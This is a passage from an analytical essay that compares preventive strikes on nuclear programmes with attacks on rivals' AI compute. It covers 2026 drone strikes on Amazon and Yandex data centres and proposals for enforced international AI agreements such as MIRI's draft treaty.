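Those inspectors could do their work because Iraq had lost the 1991 war. The coalition drove Iraq's army out of Kuwait and then made inspections a condition of the ceasefire, while sanctions restricted Iraq's trade. The National Interest's *Israel's Deadly Air Force Took out Saddam Hussein's Only Nuclear Reactor* describes the war as effectively ending the programme. The United States still used force after the ceasefire. In January 1993 its navy fired cruise missiles at an enrichment plant to punish Iraq for obstructing the inspectors, and in December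 1998 American and British forces bombed the country for four days. The 1998 bombing seems to have hit only one site relevant to nuclear weapons.

This was a limited defeat of the kind Clausewitz allowed for. The coalition beat Saddam Hussein's army in the field and dictated terms about weapons without occupying Baghdad or removing him from power, and this was enough to keep Iraq from building a bomb. So lasting denial required winning a war, but not total conquest. Nobody could impose such terms on China or the United States without first dealing with their nuclear forces.

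Ending Iraq's nuclear programme did not prevent war, either. By 2003 the Bush administration believed that Iraq had revived its weapons programmes, and it invaded. The American-led Iraq Survey Group later concluded that the nuclear programme had ended in 1991. The United States had spent 12 years keeping Iraq from restarting it, and went to war because it could not tell that this had worked.

### Iran: twelve days in June 2025

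Israel began bombing Iran on 13 June 2025. On 22 June the United States joined in and attacked the enrichment plants at Natanz and Fordow and the nuclear complex at Isfahan. Iran fired missiles at Israeli cities and, after giving notice, at an American base in Qatar. A ceasefire took effect on 24 June. At that point the campaign looked like a larger version of the Syrian raid, a limited attack followed by a limited reply.

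Estimates of the delay ranged from a few months to many years. President Trump said the strikes had "obliterated" the sites. The Defense Intelligence Agency, in a preliminary report leaked within days, estimated a setback of a few months. The director of the CIA said Iran would need years to rebuild key facilities, the Pentagon later estimated one to two years, and Israel's atomic energy commission said many years. Rafael Grossi, the head of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites for the United Nations, thought Iran could be enriching some uranium again within months.

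Some of these people had political reasons for their answers, but they were also measuring different things. Restoring a few rows of centrifuges might take months, while rebuilding an industry might take years. Similarly, a rival that had lost its largest data centres could train small models again long before it regained its earlier capacity.

The estimates remain unsettled because nobody has been able to check them. Iran has not let inspectors return to any of the bombed sites, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). The bombing destroyed or badly damaged all the enrichment plants that the IAEA had been inspecting. But on 12 June 2025 Iran had declared another plant, at Isfahan, and inspectors were due to visit it on the day the bombing began. In November 2026 the IAEA still did not know exactly where the plant was or whether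 it held nuclear material.

Iran's existing uranium is a bigger worry. On 13 June 2025 the IAEA estimated that Iran had 440.9 kilograms enriched to near weapons grade. EconoTimes' *IAEA Chief Presses Iran for Access as Uranium Stockpile Remains Unverified* (2026) reports that the agency can no longer establish how much there is or where it is. The IAEA estimates that about 42 kilograms of this material, if enriched further, would be enough for one bomb, so the stock could supply about ten. Most of the enrichment work is already done, so Iran might need only a small plant to finish. The equivalent in AI is a copy of a model's weights that survives the loss of the data centre, and weights are far easier to hide than uranium.

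In 2012 Fuhrmann and Kreps gave three reasons to expect an attack on Iran to disappoint. The programme was spread over many sites, it might include secret ones, and Iran had the experts to rebuild without foreign help. The number of sites mattered less than they expected, because Israel and the United States had enough aircraft to hit all the known plants. Their warning about secret sites now seems right. Outsiders cannot judge whether they were right about Iran's ability to rebuild.

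The loss of inspections is itself a drawback of the attack. Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring can't proceed* (2026) reports that in November 2026 Iran told the IAEA it could not discuss monitoring while the American president was threatening its nuclear sites. Tehran also complained that Washington was offering up to $20 million for information about the programme, and demanded that the IAEA keep what it learned confidential. The reward suggests that American intelligence also has gaps. Hendrycks and Khoja hope that the threat of sabotage will push AI powers to accept inspections, but the threat of attack has so far made Iran less willing to accept them.

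### The war that began in February 2026

On 28 February 2026, eight months after the ceasefire, the United States and Israel attacked Iran again. The opening strikes killed Iran's supreme leader, Ayatollah Ali Khamenei, and many other senior officials and commanders. This time Trump announced "major combat operations". He named Iran's missile industry and navy as targets as well as its nuclear programme, and urged Iranians to take over their government.

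More than nine months later the war has not ended. In June there was a memorandum of understanding, a ceasefire and talks in Switzerland, but Iran closed the Strait of Hormuz again as the talks began (Pamuk, Graham and Ramadan, 2026, *US-Iran talks go into Day 2 after Trump threats, Hormuz closure*). By 11 July Trump had declared the ceasefire over (Holland and Alashray, 2026, *Trump says US, Iran agree to continue talks but ceasefire over*). Another truce followed in August. Al-Monitor's *Another US-Iran truce, same Hormuz standoff* (2026) reported that two major diplomatic efforts had produced pauses but no lasting agreement.

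On 7 December 2026, talks were stalled and the United States and Iran were still exchanging strikes, though less intensely than at first, according to ABC News' *Iran live updates* (2026). The US Navy was blockading Iranian ports, and Iran said it controlled the Strait of Hormuz and had attacked ships passing through it. PBS News' *F-16 crashed near Strait of Hormuz after ‘incorrect targeting’* (2026) reports that an American F-16 crashed near the strait on 4 December after another American aircraft targeted it by mistake, following what the US military called Iranian drone and missile threats.

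### Did denial grow into war?

There is a good case that the June attack on Iran's nuclear programme led to the second campaign. It damaged the programme but did not verifiably end it, and the attackers lost the inspectors who could have told them what remained. A state in that position has to live with the doubt or attack again. The first campaign also made a second one look less risky, because it exposed how weak Iran's air defences were.

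But the war also had other causes. Israel and Iran had fought through allied militias for decades and had fired missiles directly at each other in 2024. Washington objected to Iran's missiles and its support for armed groups as well as its uranium. Killing a head of state and calling for a revolution are attempts to defeat a government, not to delay its nuclear programme, and Israel and the United States might have made them even if inspectors had confirmed that every enrichment plant was destroyed. Most of the fighting since the summer has been about shipping.

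The nuclear programme was probably one of several causes of the wider war, and the June strikes probably made that war easier to start without making it inevitable. The raids on Osirak and al Kibar were not followed by wider wars, so limited strikes do not always escalate. Still, by the following spring the June campaign could no longer be called a success on the grounds that it had stayed limited.

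Whatever caused the war, its results should trouble both sides of the argument about AI. As far as anyone outside knows, Iran still has no nuclear weapon, and a supporter of the strikes can fairly count that as denial. But the attackers went from destroying plants to killing the country's leaders. Although their enemy had no nuclear weapons and a far smaller economy, they have neither reached a settlement nor gained a clear picture of the state of its uranium. Stephen N R, in *Has Iran moved closer to a nuclear bomb while inspectors are kept out?*, writes that Iran has raised the prospect of enriching to 90%, which is weapons grade.

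Iran could not bomb American enrichment plants, so it retaliated in other ways. It closed the Strait of Hormuz, which pushed up the price of oil in the months before American elections, and it hit commercial cloud facilities in the Gulf. Long before the war, Fuhrmann had listed the closure of the strait as a consequence that American officials would have to consider. China would have many more ways to retaliate than Iran does.

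### Why the United States did not attack China's programme

The closest precedents for an attack on a major power are two attacks that were considered but never carried out. In the early 1960s President John F. Kennedy dreaded a Chinese bomb. One adviser recalled that Kennedy expected the first Chinese test to be "historically the most significant and worst event of the 1960s". Burr and Richelson (2000), in *Whether to "Strangle the Baby in the Cradle"*, used declassified documents to show that his government did much more than talk about the threat. According to one official, Kennedy wondered aloud about sending an "anonymous airplane" to destroy the Chinese facilities, adding that "they've only got a couple".

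In an April 1963 study, the US Joint Chiefs of Staff considered methods ranging from diplomatic pressure to nuclear attacks on weapons facilities. They found "no guarantee" that even open force would make China accept a test ban. They preferred joint action with the Soviet Union, but Khrushchev would not take part. The CIA and the Pentagon then considered covert options, including a raid by commandos from Taiwan. Taiwan's spy chief and Kennedy's national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, discussed ways of delaying the Chinese programme.

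The case for attacking China's nuclear programme weakened when Robert Johnson, a State Department planner, studied what a Chinese bomb would do. He concluded in late 1963 that it would not threaten major American interests or change the balance of power in East Asia. Documents in *The United States and the Chinese Nuclear Program, 1960-1964* (Burr and Richelson, 2001) show that he also doubted an attack would have a lasting effect, because the United States could not be sure of destroying the whole programme and China could rebuild what it lost. The Diplomat's *How a State Department Study Prevented Nuclear War With China* (2017) cites a White House aide who thought the study had made preventive war largely irrelevant at the State Department.

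According to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Considered ’64 Bombing to Keep China Nuclear-Free*, Bundy wrote "I'm for this" on a memo about a possible strike on China's nuclear programme. But on 15 September 1964 President Lyndon Johnson's senior advisers opposed an unprovoked attack by the United States alone. Johnson was running for election and wanted no confrontation, and the Soviet Union still would not help. China tested its bomb on 16 October.

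The bomb China tested contained enriched uranium, but American analysts had assumed it would use plutonium. In 1962 they had not recognised the plant at Lanzhou as an enrichment plant. An attack planned around plutonium might have destroyed a reactor that China did not need for its first bomb. A state could make the same kind of mistake if it bombed the largest data centres because it expected danger from one very large training run, and the advance came from better algorithms somewhere else.

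The forecast that China would become more reckless once it had the bomb was also wrong, and an American president visited Beijing within eight years. Few people now think the United States should have fought a war with China in the 1960s to keep it from getting the bomb. A strategist might still regret the decision not to strike, because 1964 was the last year in which the United States could have done so without any risk of nuclear retaliation.

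### The Soviet threat of 1969

Five years later, after China had tested a hydrogen bomb, the Soviet Union considered attacking the same programme. Soviet and Chinese troops had fought over an island in a border river in March 1969. In August a Soviet diplomat in Washington asked an American official how the United States would react if Moscow bombed China's nuclear sites, and hints of an attack appeared in the press. Fuhrmann counts this among the few times a state seriously considered striking the nuclear facilities of a country that already had nuclear weapons.

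Historians still argue about whether Moscow meant its threat. Moscow may have intended it mainly to force China to negotiate, and it had that effect. The Soviet premier met his Chinese counterpart at Beijing airport in September, and talks about the border opened in October. The threat was a fair success as coercion over the border but achieved nothing as denial, because China kept its nuclear programme.

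Soviet planners had several reasons not to attack. China's arsenal was small and crude, but they could not be certain of destroying all of it, and a single surviving bomb might have reached a city in the Soviet Far East. Bombing might also have led to a long land war with the most populous country in the world. The Nixon administration also made it known that it did not want China crushed. Washington had sought Moscow's cooperation against China in 1963 and been refused, and the same happened to Moscow when it sounded out Washington in 1969. A state thinking of attacking American or Chinese AI would probably look for similar support and fail to get it.

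### The targets that states chose

Iraq, Syria and Iran were all much weaker than the countries that attacked them, and none had nuclear weapons. Governments attack when they expect to succeed and can withstand the retaliation, so the attacks that happened are the ones that looked easiest. *Unfair fights*, a study of nascent nuclear programmes, finds that preventive conflict is more likely when the two sides start out very unequal in power. On this account, a rising state that is about to match its rival's power is less likely to be attacked than people often suppose.

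This kind of selection makes the past a poor guide to how dangerous an attack on a major power would be. Under the decision rule from the previous section, an attack was worthwhile only if the chance of general war stayed below 10%. The two Israeli raids caused no general war, but even if the chance were 78% per raid, two raids would both avoid one about one time in 20. To be 95% confident that the chance was below 10%, we would need 29 attacks on countries like China or the United States without a general war, and there have been no such attacks.

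The closest thing to an exception came in 1991, when Iraq fired Scud missiles at Dimona, the centre of Israel's nuclear programme. Israel almost certainly had nuclear weapons by then but did not use them. However, the missiles landed nowhere near the site, the two countries were already on opposite sides of a war, and the United States was pressing Israel to stay out of it. Israel's restraint is therefore weak evidence of how it would have responded to a successful attack.

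The choice of targets can also bias the evidence the other way. Attackers pick the programmes that frighten them most, which may belong to the governments most determined to rebuild, and this could make attacks look less effective than they would be against a less determined rival. Decisions not to attack are also evidence. When American and Soviet leaders looked closely at bombing a large country's nuclear programme, they found that they could not be sure of hitting the right targets, that the country could rebuild, and that nobody would help them. All three objections apply at least as strongly to attacking a rival's AI.

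## What wartime attacks on data centres show

Until 2026, evidence about how an AI programme would cope with bombing came mostly from attacks on reactors and enrichment plants. Since March 2026, Iran, Russia and Ukraine have all attacked data centres. *The environmental risks from attacks on data centres* (2026), written for CEOBS, a British charity that studies the environmental effects of war, cites a conservative count of 27 attacks by 17 October. Microsoft had reported Russian missile strikes on Ukrainian government data centres in 2022, but the newer targets include large commercial sites, which are more like the buildings where companies train AI.

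### Iran and Amazon's sites in the Gulf

On 1 March 2026, a day after the United States and Israel opened their second campaign against Iran, Iranian drones hit two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates. Another drone damaged a third site, in Bahrain, when it exploded nearby. According to The Record's *Iranian drone strikes hit Amazon data centers in Gulf, disrupting cloud services*, the strikes damaged the buildings and their power supply, and water from the fire-suppression systems caused more damage. The attack disrupted about 60 services of Amazon Web Services (AWS), the company's cloud-computing business.

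Cloud companies plan for losing a building. AWS divides each region into availability zones with separate power, cooling and networks, so that customers can shift their work if one zone fails. Its Emirates region has three zones, and the drones disabled two at once. Standard recovery plans failed as a result, according to *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions* (Christian, 2026). Three large Emirati banks and the ride-hailing service Careem had outages. Some customers could not move to a working region because local rules required them to keep their data in the country.

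Planning for the loss of two sites at once is expensive. If three equal sites must be able to carry on after losing one, each can normally run two-thirds full. To carry on after losing two, each can run only one-third full, so the company needs twice as many machines for the same work. Companies have had little reason to pay for that because accidents rarely disable two sites on the same day, but an attacker can choose to hit several at once.

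Recovery has been slow. On 15 September AWS said it had permanently lost the customer data in one Emirati zone and in every zone in Bahrain, according to *Ukrainian drone strikes have plunged Russia’s internet into crisis*, an explainer from the independent Russian news outlet Meduza. Six months after the attack, AWS was still trying to recover data in the other two Emirati zones. In March it had reported damage to only two Emirati zones and one in Bahrain, so later strikes or failures probably added to the losses. But AWS also said that most customers were running again in other regions, using backups or data they had managed to copy, in a notice quoted in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Ukraine’s Attacks on Russian Data Centers Lay Bare a Global Risk*.

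Iran's Fars News Agency said the Bahrain strike was meant to identify how such centres supported the enemy's military and intelligence work. *Iran's attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the US military uses AWS and runs Anthropic's Claude on it for some intelligence tasks, though it is unclear whether the strikes affected this use. Sean Gorman, a US Air Force contractor quoted in DefenseScoop's *Commercial data centers emerge as targets in modern warfare*, said AWS keeps its classified and sensitive government work in the United States. He thought Iran mainly wanted to frighten the region and cause enough economic pain to make Washington stop bombing. If he is right, the attack was an attempt at compellence that has so far failed.

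The threat of more attacks may have slowed AI more than the drones did. Iran has threatened Stargate UAE, a planned campus in Abu Dhabi that would be the largest AI facility outside the United States. The project is now reportedly under review, according to the Council on Foreign Relations. In October, Iran's security chief warned that data centres and undersea cables would be targets if the fighting resumed. The 2026 model of attacks on compute assumes that a defender keeps building on schedule. That looks doubtful if even a threat can put a project this large under review. But American companies can build in Texas instead, so the delay to American AI as a whole is probably small.

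Iran also hit American-owned computers without attacking American territory. Any state that wants to damage a rival's AI can do the same if the rival's companies build data centres abroad, and it might expect a milder response than if it attacked the rival's own territory.

### Ukraine and Yandex

In September 2026, Russian strikes on Ukrainian data centres disrupted the internet and television broadcasts. Ukraine had moved its critical government and banking systems abroad in 2022, according to *Data centre warfare* (2026) by DIESL, a university research group on digital security. Russia was more exposed than Ukraine because its own rules and Western sanctions had concentrated its systems in data centres at home.

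Kyiv retaliated against Yandex, which runs Russia's most popular search engine along with taxi, payment and cloud businesses. Ukrainian drones hit its data centre at Sasovo on 8 October, another at Kaluga the next day, and a third near Vladimir on 11 October. Sasovo and Vladimir shut down completely. Kaluga, a 63-megawatt site described in Tom's Hardware's *Ukrainian drones strike largest data center in Russia*, lost several of its modules. Yandex had six large data centres and had regularly practised losing one. If the six were equal, it needed to keep only a sixth of its capacity spare to cope with losing one, but it would have needed to keep half spare to cope with losing three.

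Ukraine's strikes on Russian data centres cut Russians off from taxis, payments and email, and some people with diabetes could not use their glucose monitors. Courts postponed hearings, according to ABC News' *Ukraine's strikes on Russian data centers disrupt key services* (2026). About 64,000 customers had been using Yandex's cloud, according to *Centra danych w Rosji* (2026), an analysis by the Warsaw research centre OSW. The failures also stopped people in Central Asia from ordering taxis through Yandex's app.

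Ukraine then widened the campaign. On 14 October it struck a data centre that Sberbank, Russia's largest bank, was still building, and four days later it struck one that serves the social network VKontakte. Both companies said their systems were working. Drones later hit a finance ministry site that reportedly holds tax records, according to Tom's Hardware's *Ukrainian drone attacks hammer Russia's finance ministry data center*. By mid-November Ukraine had hit data centres in six regions.

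The October targets held about 11% of Russia's data-centre capacity. A month later the companies had restored most services, but full repairs could take up to six months, according to The Moscow Times' *Russia's AI Ambitions Take a Hit With Ukrainian Data Center Strikes* (2026). Yandex recovered 97.16% of its cloud customers' data and wrote off the rest, which had been on badly damaged equipment with no backups on its platform (Meduza, *Yandex admits it cannot restore nearly 3% of customer data*, 2026).

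### What happened to Russia's AI

The Sasovo and Vladimir sites also housed the three supercomputers Yandex uses to train AI models. In mid-October, four computing specialists were convinced that the company's computing capacity had suffered serious damage. Both sites draw in outside air for cooling, which can carry in soot that short-circuits boards the fire never touches. Cleaning might take months and replacing ruined Nvidia chips might take years, according to Meduza's *Ukrainian strikes on Yandex’s data centers could set back Russia’s AI development* (2026).

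On 26 October Yandex said that all three machines were unharmed, that it had moved them somewhere safer, and that they would resume training language models once they were running again (The Moscow Times' *Yandex Supercomputers Unscathed After Ukrainian Strikes, Company Says* (2026)). The company has an interest in reassuring its customers and shareholders. But if its statement is true, Ukraine kept Russia's best-known AI computers idle for at least two weeks without destroying them.

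If chips survive an attack, that would matter for estimates of delay, because the 2026 model begins with a share of compute destroyed. An attacker can see from satellite pictures that a building has burned, but it cannot easily tell whether the chips inside still work or where their owner has taken them. To use the surviving chips, the owner needs another building with enough power and cooling, which may take a long time to find. Putting the building out of action may be enough for a state that wants to stop one training run, but surviving chips are a serious problem if it wants a delay of years.

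How much a loss matters also depends on how fast the country can replace it. Suppose a country permanently loses 11% of its computing power. If its stock had been growing 2.5-fold a year, the loss immediately sets it back six to seven weeks. If sanctions had held growth to 20% a year, the setback is nearly eight months. Russia is much closer to the second case because it cannot easily buy advanced chips. China is somewhere in between, and the United States is closest to the first.

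None of these attacks is known to have stopped a frontier training run. Yandex's supercomputers use Nvidia's A100 chip, released in 2020, and a Kremlin-aligned university puts Russia as much as three to five years behind the United States and China, according to the Council on Foreign Relations. The Amazon sites in the Gulf mainly served businesses and governments.

### How Russia responded

Moscow had expected some of this. In late August President Vladimir Putin signed a decree that lets the government temporarily take over critical infrastructure if its owners fail to protect it, including from drones. Antoniuk (2026) reports in *Russian data centers face new security requirements amid Ukraine's drone threats* that some data centres had begun to shield their outdoor equipment by early September.

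After the strikes, Putin ordered private data centres to reserve 10% of their available capacity for the state (Meduza, *Putin orders private data centers in Russia to reserve 10%*, 2026). By then, Russian cloud servers were 90% full and some companies were moving to Kazakhstan, according to Udinmwen (*Russian companies are allegedly looking abroad for data centers*, 2026).

Russia reserved a much smaller share than the 90% that the defender in the 2026 model gives to a single AI project, and it did so to keep information systems running. A government that expected superintelligence within a year might choose differently, but it would still have banks, hospitals and an army that needed computers. Russia's experience is a reason to think that the model's defender moves its chips too readily.

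### Whether data centres are effective targets

Two days after the Vladimir strike, the strategic historian Phillips O'Brien wrote in *Targeting Data Centers As An Effective Tool Of War* (2026) that the attacks were almost certainly a sign that states will regard data centres as effective and legitimate strategic targets. He expects all sides to attack them even in conflicts short of war, as they learn how important these sites are. He was especially interested in information warfare, which he now thinks matters far more than tanks.

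He is clearly right that the strikes were an effective way to hurt Russia, since Ukraine disrupted daily life across the country with a light load of explosives. The evidence on information warfare is weaker. President Volodymyr Zelensky said that there were fewer Russian bots on social media after the strikes, but others soon disputed this. Most services returned within a month, which suggests that an attacker would have to keep striking to keep up the pressure, as Ukraine has done.

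His prediction about conflicts short of war already has one possible example. On 18 October someone tried to set fire to a data centre in Vilnius, and Lithuania's prime minister blamed Russia. CEOBS thinks the arsonists were probably targeting equipment for Starlink, the satellite internet service. If states come to treat such sabotage as routine, an attack on an AI company might seem less shocking than it would today. That would help an attacker who used fire or hacking more than an attacker who used missiles.

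### From a cloud provider to a training run

In one respect, a training run is easier to stop than a cloud business. A cloud company can move customers to other sites a few at a time, but a large run needs thousands of closely linked chips working together. Sam Winter-Levy, whom Kahn quotes, notes that knocking out some of a data centre's chillers can take it fully offline. But the run's owner has a better chance of saving its work. The customers who lost everything in the Gulf had kept their data only in the damaged buildings, while an AI developer can easily store copies of a half-trained model on another continent.

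Frontier sites are also larger. A gigawatt campus has about 16 times the capacity of the Kaluga site and is spread over more buildings, so an attacker would probably need more drones to disable it. A government that thought its future depended on the campus would defend it better than Russia defended Yandex. One analyst told ABC News that Russia has too little air defence to cover such a big country. The United States and China have the same problem, but both could concentrate their air defences around a few vital sites.

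Distance is another difference. Iran is just across the Gulf from the Emirates, and Yandex's sites are within several hundred kilometres of Ukraine. American and Chinese data centres are an ocean apart, so cheap drones could reach them only from ships, nearby countries or inside the target country. Long-range missiles could cover the distance, but they cost far more and are much easier to mistake for a nuclear attack.

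### What Russia's restraint is worth

Russia has the world's largest nuclear arsenal, and the doctrine it published in November 2024 allows it to consider nuclear use if it detects a massive launch of aircraft, missiles or drones across its border. Yet Ukraine has bombed Russian data centres for weeks without provoking a nuclear response. This is evidence that attacks on a nuclear power's computing infrastructure don't always lead to disaster.

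The 27 attacks counted by mid-October belong mainly to two wars, so they are hardly better evidence about the risk of general war than Israel's two raids on Iraq and Syria. Showing that the risk per attack on a major power is below 10% would take 29 attacks without a general war, but many of the 27 hit countries without nuclear weapons, and attacks within the same war are not independent tests. Once Russia had let the first strike on Yandex pass without using nuclear weapons, its restraint after the second was much less informative.

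Russia also had less reason to escalate than the victim would have in most AI scenarios. It had been attacking Ukrainian data centres, so it could recognise the strikes on Yandex as a reply in kind. Ukraine could not use the time it gained to build a superintelligence and dominate Russia, and Russia was too far behind in AI to have lost a chance of dominating anyone else. A government that believed it was months from a decisive advantage would value its data centres far more than Russia did.

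Both wars were also well under way. When the drones reached Sasovo, Russia had been fighting Ukraine for more than four and a half years and was already bombing its power grid. The United States was already bombing Iran when the first drone hit an Amazon building. No one in either case had to decide whether losing a data centre was a reason to go to war, which is the first decision a government would face after an attack in peacetime.

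## What denial leads to: repeated attacks, an enforced agreement or mutual restraint

A successful attack on a rival's AI delays the rival by between a few weeks and a few years, and the value of that time depends on how the attacker uses it. The attacker can strike again whenever the rival recovers, work towards an agreement that both sides enforce, or accept a relationship in which neither tries to stop the other.

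### Holding a major power down by force

An attacker has to know where its targets are, and small AI sites are much harder to find than large ones. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) think intelligence services can probably locate data centres with the equivalent of 10,000 H100 chips. They are unsure about sites with 1,000 and expect real difficulty below 100. If algorithms keep improving at the present rate, a training run that takes 100,000 chips today will need only 1,000 in about four years. By then, an attacker could no longer rely on satellites to find its targets.

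To find smaller sites, Scher and colleagues would use compulsory registration, sales records, inspections, interviews with technicians and police stings against smugglers. Governments have these powers at home, but a foreign state could use them in China or the United States only if the government there cooperated or could no longer refuse. Chip production is also hard to stop from abroad. Export controls can cut off foreign deliveries, but a country that makes its own chips keeps adding to its stock unless someone repeatedly destroys its factories or puts inspectors inside them.

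Victors impose terms like these on defeated states, as the coalition did on Iraq after 1991. After the First World War, the Allies limited Germany's army to 100,000 men, banned it from having tanks and military aircraft, and sent officers to inspect its arms industry. Germany secretly trained tank crews and pilots in the Soviet Union, and the inspectors left in 1927. *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake* (Dodge and Hochberg, National Institute for Public Policy, 2026) notes that the victors knew about the violations but lacked the political will to act. A state that hopes to hold down China or the United States for decades without first defeating it in war is attempting more than the Allies achieved with a defeated Germany.

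The risk of war also accumulates. Suppose the attacks needed to keep a rival from building dangerous AI carry a 3% chance of general war each year. Over ten years the chance is 26%, and over twenty it is 46%. The attacker in the original example could accept a total risk of 10%, which it would reach in about three and a half years.

A government might still accept the burden of attacking repeatedly if it expected its own AI to pull so far ahead that the rival could never catch up. But it would then hold the dominance it had set out to deny the rival, and the attacks would have been the first stage of a bid for victory. The rival would have good reason to see them that way from the start.

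Dodge and Hochberg recommend a peaceful form of permanent denial, in which the United States and its allies cut China off from chips, chipmaking machines, cloud computing, software and skilled people. This needs no access to Chinese territory. But they cite estimates that these chokepoints have a half-life of five to ten years, and they admit that enforcement is leaky. They also want the United States to develop AI as fast as possible to keep its military superiority, so their aim goes well beyond delay.

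### How threats might lead to inspection

Hendrycks and Khoja see sabotage as a step towards an agreement. They argue that wary governments will not halt development unless they can detect violations and stop them, and that no government will hurry to set up inspections without a strong reason. If each side can wreck the other's projects, both have a reason to agree and a way to enforce the agreement. They expect states to prefer this arrangement to an all-out race that each treats as a national emergency. Governments would rely on spying and hacking at first, and could later add chips that report their location and AI-assisted inspections of data centres.

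The Cold War gives this argument some support. The United States and the Soviet Union signed their first treaties limiting nuclear missiles and missile defences in 1972, when neither could hope to disarm the other.

A government that admits inspectors only because it fears an attack has good reason to hide what it can. Suppose it values a secret AI programme at 20 units and would lose 100 if caught. On average, it gains from cheating if the chance of detection is below 20%. A threat of sabotage raises the penalty, but it also encourages the government to scatter and conceal its chips, which makes detection less likely. A government that fears losing control of superintelligence values a secret programme less. If it values the programme at only 5 units, a 5% chance of detection is enough to deter it. An agreement based on shared fear of the technology therefore needs much less policing than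 one based on fear of attack.

### The MIRI draft agreement

Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) wrote their draft treaty for a world in which Washington and Beijing both believe that superintelligence built with anything like today's methods could kill everyone. Scher's group concedes that the political will for such a treaty does not exist yet.

The draft limits training by the number of arithmetic operations a run uses.

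| Operations in the training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Fewer than 10^22 | Developers need no approval |
| 10^22 to 10^24 | American and Chinese inspectors must both approve the run in writing, on site |
| More than 10^24 | Nobody may carry out the run |

Training the Chinese model R1 took about 4 × 10^24 operations, so the upper limit is below what developers had reached by early 2025. Scher and colleagues set it low because nobody knows how large a training run must be to produce a dangerous model.

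Owners would have 120 days to place any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s in a declared and monitored site. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, and need about a week to reach the lower limit and two years to reach the upper one. Owners could keep their chips and continue running existing models. Inspectors would use cameras and power measurements, and would repeat some of the declared computations to check that owners had described them honestly. They could also require connections between chips that are too slow for large-scale training. Other monitors would track each new chip from the factory to the data centre.

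These limits would not last if algorithms kept improving. If algorithms became three times as efficient each year, the 16-chip limit would have to fall to one chip in about two and a half years. The draft therefore also bans research that would make general-purpose AI more capable or cheaper to train. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading companies employ about 5,000 researchers, few enough for governments to interview many of them and keep track of where they work. But they admit that a few people pursuing a completely different approach to AI might need only ordinary computers.

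Governments would normally begin with sanctions against a violator. As a last resort, any member could take what the draft calls "Protective Actions", which include cyberattacks, seizing chips and military strikes on AI hardware. The attacker would have to announce its targets and the conditions under which it would stop. It could not use the attack to overthrow a government or annex territory, and the other members would promise not to retaliate. These rules would limit the attack to the narrow goal of denial, but a government whose data centres had been hit might retaliate anyway.

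The draft is weakest at constraining its two most powerful members, the United States and China. They would at first be the only members of the governing council, which acts by consensus, so either could veto a surprise inspection of its own territory or a finding that it had attacked someone without good reason. Scher and colleagues expect each country's intelligence service, along with whistleblowers, to make up for this. A suspicious government might then have to decide whether to attack based on the uncertain evidence that inspections were meant to replace.

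A member might also have very little time to act. Suppose a dangerous model takes 10^27 operations, a thousand times the upper limit. A data centre the size of Colossus 2 could do that in about eight days at the speed the draft assumes for each chip. The draft's ordinary procedure gives an accused state five days to explain itself, and one more to admit inspectors once the council has ordered an inspection. A member can skip these steps in an emergency, but it would still have to prepare an attack on a major power within a week.

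Destroying the world's AI chips and the factories that make them would give much more warning, because a violator might need a decade or more to rebuild. Scher and colleagues prefer to keep the chips so that people can go on using existing AI. They also mention the option of having American and Chinese officials install switches that let each country permanently disable the other's chips. Either country could then stop its rival's training without bombing, but both governments would have to agree to the switches first.

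### Whether China would cheat

Dodge and Hochberg think China would sign an AI treaty and break it. They argue that American law would force American companies to comply, while the Communist Party would make sure that Chinese companies did not. They also suspect that China favours arms control because it is behind and wants everyone else to slow down. They think inspection would hardly help, because the same model can write a legal brief or a phishing campaign, and inspectors would have nothing to count. According to their own note, Anthropic's Claude largely wrote the part of the article containing the inspection argument.

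A defender of the draft can reply that its limits apply mainly to training, which takes large numbers of chips that inspectors can count. Dodge and Hochberg themselves want Washington to control chips much more strictly, including those already in circulation. Better tracking for that purpose would also make a treaty easier to verify.

If research had really stopped, the other members could tolerate a fair amount of small-scale cheating. A violator with 1,000 hidden chips could pass the draft's upper limit in 12 days, but it would need more than 30 years to perform 10^27 operations.

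The Soviet record, which Dodge and Hochberg cite as a warning, is mixed. The Biological Weapons Convention had no inspections, and the Soviet Union violated it with an enormous secret programme. Under a 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, American inspectors watched the Soviet Union destroy more than 1,800 of them. Washington later accused Russia of testing a missile that the treaty banned, but the inspections had ended by then. Moscow seems to have cheated mostly where it did not expect inspectors to catch it, which supports strict inspections. Inspections would do much less to enforce a ban on research, because research leaves little for inspectors to find, so Dodge and Hochberg's pessimism about such a ban seems justified.

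### Force against those outside the agreement

If the United States and China both agreed to the limits, they would use force mainly against others. They would still have to enforce the limits abroad. Scher and colleagues estimate that without global enforcement, a joint halt would last only a couple of years before another country caught up.

This is far easier than stopping each other. Most other countries depend on chips from companies that the coalition could regulate. A violator with a few hidden sites would be more like Syria in 2007 than a superpower, and it would have no superpower on its side. The commitment problem would also be less severe, because the attackers would have halted their own programmes. Denying dangerous AI to a weak violator could therefore remain a much narrower goal than defeating it in war.

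Russia is an exception because it has nuclear weapons, and so is either of the two leading members if it changes its mind. The draft lets a state leave on 12 months' notice, but only if it first gives up or disables its large groups of chips. If a nuclear power refused to do so, the others would face nearly the same choice as now, but would know where most of its chips were.

Governments are a long way from such a treaty. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) reports that the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on 30 November 2026 for an international agreement that humans must always keep control of AI. His proposed "Manchester Compact" has four commitments: people can tell when AI is going wrong and step in, developers disclose risks and incidents, independent experts check the developers' work, and AI serves the public good. The announcement contains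 no limits on compute and no penalties.

Britain hopes the G20 group of large economies will sign the compact in November 2027, according to ABC News' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026). Burnham had already offered Britain as an honest broker in September, Stanciuc reported in *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency* (2026). That month, President Trump wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT". China had proposed its own World AI Cooperation Organization in July 2025, which Dodge and Hochberg regard as an attempt to set the rules in Beijing's favour.

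Burnham worries most about AI that improves itself without human direction, which is close to Hendrycks and Khoja's red line. Even a compact without penalties might therefore help bring about the change in norms they expect.

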